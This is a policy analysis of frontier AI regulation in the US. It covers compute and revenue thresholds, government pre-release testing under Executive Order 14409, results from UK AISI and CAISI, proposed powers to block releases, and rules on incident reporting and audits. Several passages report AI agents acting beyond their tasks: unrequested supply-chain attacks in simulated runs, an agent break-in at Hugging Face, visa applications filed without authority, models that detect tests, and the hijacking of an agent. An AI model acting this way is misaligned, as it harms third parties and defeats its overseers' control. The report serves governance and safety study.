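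Training compute is also a poor way to compare different kinds of models. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a specialized biology model might be dangerous at a much smaller size. California's law has no lower threshold for biology models. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would not cover a model of any size trained only on viral genomes.

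### Small developers and open weights

Revenue thresholds exempt small companies from the heavier duties, which addresses part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint. But a model can be dangerous before its developer earns any revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would avoid the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

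Bommasani and colleagues advised against general measures of company size because a small company can have an influential model, citing DeepSeek as an example. They also warned that such measures could catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The second problem hardly arises under SB 53, because a company must train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations before its revenue matters. The first problem remains, and California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to legislate again.

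The FRONTIER Act reduces this gap. Its revenue test is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. The $1 billion spending test is the main limit on which developers are in the large tier, since most companies that spend that much on AI have at least some sales. But a developer with no revenue would still fall outside that tier, because the bill requires developers to meet both tests. Congress could close the gap by requiring only one.

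Open-weight models are also hard to cover. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it and so stay below the revenue threshold, even while thousands of other people run and modify copies. The people who modify copies are also unlikely to be covered, because SB 53 applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Someone who cheaply removes the safeguards from a large open model therefore appears to remain outside the law. A threshold based on the number of users would not solve this, since the developer of an open model often cannot tell how many people use it.

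### Why lawmakers still use compute

The main advantage of compute is that developers plan their computing budgets before training, so they can tell whether a law will apply to them and prepare for it. California relies on these plans by covering a developer once it has started training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Capability can be tested only once a model exists, which is too late for a duty about how the developer trains it.

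Compute is also fairly cheap to measure, and companies that operate data centers can check a developer's figure. Outside checks matter because many companies may do nothing if they alone decide whether a rule covers them, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier New York policy on AI. Revenue has a similar advantage because accountants already audit it.

Capability tests measure more directly what legislators care about. If a law aims to prevent cyberattacks, it makes sense to cover models that are good at finding software flaws, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified benchmark. But it is hard to agree on which tests to trust. Regulators limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which any competent laboratory can measure. There is no comparable standard for how much a model helps someone make a weapon, and a developer could dispute a result that brought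 it under a costly law.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to identify models worth a closer look. SB 53 partly works this way. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a safety framework, in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This approach is sensible for models above the compute threshold, but it misses dangerous models below it.

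The EU's rules handle risky models below the compute threshold better than the others compared here. The EU regulator can treat a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its performance on benchmarks or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that these measures miss. As a result, a developer below the threshold cannot be certain it will stay outside the rules.

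### Moving the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds answer the efficiency objection by saying that governments can adjust the number. But legislators first have to decide what the law should cover, because different aims require opposite adjustments. The threshold has to fall as training methods improve if the law is meant to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability, but it has to rise as developers use more computing power if the law is meant to cover only the frontier.

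From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions so that they apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must also consider whether developers can determine before training whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

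Another federal proposal would make the definition even harder to change. The energy secretary could suggest a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review the thresholds at least every two years and let the official raise them by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to aim for the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. But if better methods made models dangerous at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the official could only document the danger, and covering those models would require a new act of Congress.

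## Government testing before release

A computing-power threshold can establish that a developer has duties, but only a test can show whether a particular model is dangerous. Test results are most useful before the model reaches customers or, if the developer publishes the weights, before anyone downloads them. Developers already voluntarily give American and British government testers early access to many frontier models, but neither country's testing institute can block a release.

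### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defense agency CISA jointly in charge. They must consult the Commerce Department, whose standards agency houses CAISI, but the order gives CAISI no role of its own.

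The test measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials choose the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a given model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Because the test is classified, a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its next model will qualify, whereas it could with a limit on training compute. But the developer can ask officials, even during development, and they may share their assessments.

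If a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These might be banks, hospitals or electricity companies that use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. A developer that offered only five days would still be within the order's terms. The period ends when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

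Officials and companies disagreed about how long this period should be. A draft in May gave the government 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the version Trump signed allowed 30. He had called off the May signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A shorter period delays developers less but limits what testers can look for. Thirty days may be plenty for a fixed set of hacking exercises but far too few to learn how a model behaves over weeks of independent work.

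The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Early access gives defenders a head start on attackers, but it also gives the chosen companies an advantage over competitors that have to wait. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the criteria for choosing the organizations that already have access remain unpublished.

Under the order's last provision on frontier models, this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The provision does not limit the government's other powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June to restrict Anthropic's models. The order also sets no consequence for a bad test result. If the NSA concludes that a model could disable a power grid, the developer may still release it unless officials find another legal basis for stopping it.

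The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems gives hackers a new target.

### The secret framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House has kept the text secret, so outsiders know about it mostly from leaks and officials' brief statements.

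The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts lower-cost open models. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), relaying Axios' anonymous sources, adds that developers must keep a model under review in a secure environment and limit their own employees' use of it for 30 days. If that is accurate, the framework goes further than the order, which does not mention internal use.

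Exempting cheaper open models from the review makes sense if they are well behind the frontier, but it becomes riskier as they catch up. A closed model with the same abilities would go through the review, even though its developer could still restrict it after release and an open model's developer could not.

CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing, and he called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

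There is a case for secrecy. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of offensive and defensive techniques, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column also doubts that anyone yet has a method for certifying a model as safe. A developer that knew the exact test questions could also train its model to do badly on them to avoid designation.

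De Mooy responds that governments can publish a threshold and still classify the test method. US export controls have long included public thresholds for encryption key length and chip performance, so companies know when the rules apply to them. A similar threshold for AI would let developers know whether to expect a review without revealing the test questions. Civil society groups have asked for at least that level of disclosure, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

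### How the two institutes work

CAISI's access began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the government examine major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Developers often supply versions with some safeguards removed, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer.

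CAISI mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It gets expertise that a standards agency lacks from TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force of specialists from the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments. A nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether an answer about a weapon is accurate enough to be dangerous, which CAISI's staff may be unable to do.

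The agreements did not require CAISI to publish its findings. It had released some assessments, but the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that the center, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing and had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

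The White House said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Closer ties might bring the testers more influence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass an industry the president supports. Outsiders could not tell whether this had happened unless the results were published.

UK AISI publishes more than CAISI. Its teams test what models can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, whether models can act independently in ways that might help them escape control, and how well safeguards hold up against a determined attacker. They report weaknesses to the developer and leave out of the public version any details that would help attackers. The institute does not certify models, and developers decide what to do with its findings.

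### What the tests found

One of UK AISI's hardest tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

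With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In a long chain of steps, a small improvement at each step also greatly raises the overall success rate. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that succeeded at 96.3 percent of steps would complete all 32 in about 30 percent of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). At 99 percent per step, it would do so in about 72 percent. The simulation has no human defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so success there does not show that a model could take over a well-protected company.

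UK AISI tested what GPT-6 Astra would do without being told to. It used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use) switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other organizations rely on. The targets were outside the scope of its task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

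This result is more worrying than a high score on the network range, because a model that attacks only on request is dangerous mainly when someone malicious uses it. But the released version of Astra has classifiers, and the test does not show how often they would have prevented the attack.

Results on safeguards are more encouraging. UK AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has examined, but its experts needed 10 minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The added time would stop a casual user, though perhaps not a patient expert.

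No public evidence shows that a government test result has stopped or delayed a frontier release. UK AISI reported its Astra findings on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI had tightened its controls in August because its own evaluation could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI also promised then to ask government agencies to evaluate Astra before deployment, so their findings may have influenced the release in ways neither side has disclosed.

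The US government changed two releases in the summer of 2026. De Mooy lists the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models and a two-week period in which OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6. The shutdown followed warnings from partners. No published test explains why OpenAI limited access.

Testing has led to security fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Fixes like this make products safer with almost no loss of capability, but they are easy to miss if one counts only blocked models.

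### Where testing breaks down

A hacking test has a clear end point, because the model either takes over the network or it doesn't. Tests for loss of control have no such end point. Testers can check whether a model copies itself, hides what it is doing or resists being switched off, but they have not agreed on how to combine the results or on what score should cause alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, says that metrics for loss of control and for AI systems that improve themselves do not yet exist, and predicts that they will take years to build.

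Even ordinary tasks are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would pass the agent even if it made a serious mistake along the way. Examining every step takes far more work, especially when an agent acts for hours.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, which weakens any test of how a model tends to behave. A model might be careful only because it detects a test, or it might treat an attack as harmless because it detects a simulation. Astra's 29.2 percent could therefore underestimate or overestimate what it would do on a real network.

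Limited time makes rare behavior hard to find. If testers run a model 300 times and see nothing harmful, they can be about 95 percent confident that the harmful behavior occurs in less than 1 percent of runs. A popular agent might perform a million tasks a day, so a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 10,000 harmful actions a day. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without harmful behavior to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and each run of a long task is expensive.

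Outside researchers cannot check classified tests for mistakes. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, where government researchers publish crash results for buyers to use. A hospital choosing between two AI systems cannot see the NSA's classified findings.

Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent, as it did with the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications. OpenAI and Anthropic ran those tests themselves, but government testers who work with weakened safeguards need containment at least as good as the developers'. An isolated network is safer but less realistic, so testers have to give up some accuracy for security.

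These incidents also happened before anyone would have applied for permission to release a model. A check at release comes too late for a model that escapes during training, or for one that a company uses internally to build its successor. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

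### A power to block

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

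The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also favored a federal testing role in the principles that Roll Call covered in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The bill could have reached the Senate within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), but in mid-October it was still a draft.

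A blocking power would fill the largest gap in the June order, which leaves officials without a clear response to a dangerous result. Court review would also improve on the export restriction that shut down Anthropic's models with little public explanation.

The case against a government power to block releases starts with the weakness of the tests. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, considers a related proposal to make developers evaluate models before using them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. If officials could block releases, vague answers to these questions would let them favor companies they like, and a court would struggle to correct them if the evidence were classified. Even a developer that wins in court may lose months,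 which can be most of its lead in this industry.

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a narrower bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

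Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary decisions. It would probably also have prevented the June action against Anthropic, so the company has an obvious interest in it. The word "imminent" could make the power nearly useless, because a test that shows a model can help design a pathogen does not show that anyone is about to make one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", a standard a regulator could satisfy with evidence about capability. The act would also let the government halt deployment, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

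California may act before Congress does. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on November 18 would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. This power would also cover models already in use, and that use may provide stronger evidence of danger than any laboratory test can. But a shutdown cuts off every customer at once, including hospitals or utilities that depend on the model, and it cannot disable copies of open weights.

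### Approval before release

Under a blocking power, a developer can release a model unless the government stops it. Approval regulation requires the developer to wait for permission, as a drug company does before selling a new medicine. The difference matters most when evidence is unclear, because under approval regulation the model then stays off the market.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's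 recommendations before release.

If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but if the NSA had too few testers, models could be released before their reviews were finished. Congress would have to fund the NSA well enough to review every covered model and substantial update on time. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the NSA because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

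An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give approval authority to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security researchers. Biometric Update expected civil liberties groups and industry to question the choice of an energy agency over an independent commission.

Drug approval works because companies and regulators broadly agree on what a trial must measure, and because a pill stays the same after approval. But an AI developer may update its model every few weeks, and customers connect it to tools that the regulator never saw. Requiring approval for every change could delay security fixes along with new capabilities, but if only major changes need approval, developers and regulators will argue about what counts as major. A national regulator also cannot stop people from downloading a foreign open model.

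Some critics think the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would intervene too late. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone, calls the bill a great first step in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, but objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The incidents of 2026 strengthen that objection. To address it, the government would have to monitor companies while they work, which is much more intrusive than testing a finished product.

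### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would give NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards. The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories handle pathogens.

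Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners and Pentagon contract inspectors work inside the firms they oversee. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while a model is still in development. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks of AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions, and could face penalties for knowingly concealing them.

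A resident examiner could see a failed containment test on the day it happened, while an outside tester might not get the model until months later. Continuous access would also ease the pressure to finish testing in 30 days. Rating hazards on a scale is more flexible than making a single yes-or-no decision, because a moderately dangerous model could be released with stronger protection.

The six-month timetable looks optimistic. Biosafety levels are based on decades of experience with particular organisms, while the metrics the framework needs for loss of control do not exist. A scale published that soon could cover hacking fairly well, but it would have to leave much of the assessment of loss of control to judgment. Companies might then treat a low rating as proof of safety.

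Examiners who spend years inside a company may also come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Their presence does not guarantee action, either. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors identified serious weaknesses before it failed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time. Rotating examiners between companies would reduce the danger of capture, but each new examiner would need time to learn the systems and would arrive knowing a competitor's secrets.

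The framework does not specify whether an examiner could halt a training run or a release. Examiners who can only report would depend on others to act on their findings. If examiners can stop work, Congress would have to decide how quickly a company can appeal and who is responsible for a mistaken order.

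## Reporting and audit duties, and who may impose them

Few governments have examiners inside AI companies, so most of what officials know about a frontier model comes from its developer. The developer's staff have seen the training data, test results and logs of the model's activity. Officials may not know the model exists until the company announces it, and the company may have been using it internally for months by then.

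Developers can share this information voluntarily, but they have the least reason to do so when the news is bad. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its model's visa applications months after the model had submitted them. A company that reports promptly may look worse than a competitor that had the same problem and kept quiet. A legal duty to report removes that disadvantage, provided that someone can catch the companies that ignore it.

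Governments have four main ways to get the information. Officials learn from notice of a training run that a powerful model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. In a published safety framework, the developer describes how it will look for dangers and what it will do about them. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. Third-party audits check whether the developer's safety controls exist and work, which matters because all the other information comes from the developer.

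### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's October 2023 order required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the work from theft and sabotage, and who held the model's weights. The company also had to hand over the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or exploit software flaws. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

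Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on work planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

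The reports were confidential, so outsiders never learned what officials did with them. Critics doubted that a statute about defense supplies could authorize routine peacetime reporting, and no court settled the question. Any president can also revoke a duty that rests on an executive order.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, makes sure its staff comply, and protects unreleased model weights, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before releasing a model. Large developers must include in this report their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Reason Foundation's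 *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

California lets each developer set its own thresholds for how safe a model must be, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own rules. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes the arrangement because it leaves room for experiment and avoids approvals before release. But fining companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less or to write vaguely.

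Other reviewers consider the law weak. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. The group quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as admitting that it "does a little, not enough".

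Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Under the law as enacted, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Separately, an incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California unless the agents' behavior involved that kind of deception.

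New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours and assigns a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies as the law's main distinguishing feature.

| | Notice of training runs | Published safety framework | Incident reports | Third-party audit |
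|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Yes | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Large developers | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Large developers | Yes | Large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (bill) | No, but large developers must register | Large developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yearly for large developers, plus continuing assessment of very large ones |
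| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the current laws listed replaces Biden's requirement that companies give notice of training runs, so state officials can read a company's general promises a year in advance and still be surprised by its next model.

### SB 53 after a year

The Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, published in November 2026, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the results. Government bodies then verify their claims. Singer and colleagues call this a critical first step that has already inspired the New York and Illinois laws.

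They also say California still needs more capable evaluators, a way to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The need for better incident information fits with the law's narrow definition of an incident. In the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and incidents like these can be serious without injuring anyone.

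California also has to decide how much detail to expect in a framework and how its staff should sort incident reports. A small office may overlook an important report if the state requires one for every minor malfunction. But the state has to require reports of more than disasters, or it will learn about dangerous behavior too late to prevent them.

It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made any model safer. The state will not publish its first anonymized summaries of incident reports until 2027. Few people are well placed to judge the law, and they move between the institutions involved. After working on Carnegie's study, one member of its writing group joined the office that receives the incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers joined OpenAI.

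### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would turn most of these state duties into federal ones. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, register with the department, undergo an annual audit, and, about every three months, report on the risks of models they use internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

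The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which is a clear improvement on California's definition. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer would have to decide whether an agent that filed real visa applications had escaped its control or just made a mistake. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that took four months to confirm a breach, as Google did in 2026, might still report on time.

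The annual audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. For very large developers, the bill would also require an assessment, at least every six months, of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the under secretary, would carry out these assessments with access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records.

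The verifiers would apply an unusual standard that requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths. At $13 million per life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss would be $1.3 billion (0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million). If its expected benefits were $20 billion, the model would pass easily. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if others received most of the benefits. The under secretary's rules could call for more caution, but the definition leaves room for very little.

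If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An audit under this bill could therefore lead to a suspension, which a report under SB 53 cannot directly trigger.

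### Who audits the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from owning a stake in its annual auditor or making payment depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia says his state is considering mandatory audits and faces the same problem (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers.

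The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim can show by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But accountants are careful partly because investors can sue them, and these verifiers would have less to fear from lawsuits. The main penalty for poor work would be losing the license. If only two or three firms were licensed, officials might hesitate to revoke a license, because very large developers would have almost nobody left to assess them. The bill would require Congress's audit agency to report each year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

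California legislators introduced two bills on auditors in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and gave a certified developer a defense against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. That would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not specify what auditors should check.

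AI auditors do not yet have an agreed standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His concern is reasonable, although his members would benefit if audits were slow to start. Two AI auditors might run different tests on the same developer and both conclude that it had done well, whereas accountants follow shared rules.

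### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 also relies on audits, but only as a promise. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the single page, which commits them to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
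- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

On December 3 the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will put the controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then, CNA (2026) reports. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards those auditors are supposed to audit.

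No audit report from any of the four layers goes to the government or the public. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that some commentators question how strict and clear the controls are. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might still face legal action, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers.

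The accord may matter more as a basis for legislation. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have endorsed outside audits will find it harder to argue that Congress should never require them, though they can still object to the details.

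### The fight over preemption

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can stop states from regulating a subject even if it sets no rules of its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

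Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

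The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state laws. Nobody had tested the FTC's theory in court by late November. But the administration can influence states without winning a case. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's legislators had already been trying to revise the act, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

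On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 4, the Great American AI Act, proposed federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. But the ban would have covered more than laws on catastrophic risk, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

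Members of both parties opposed the ban. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the ban to get state measures struck down in court. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good.

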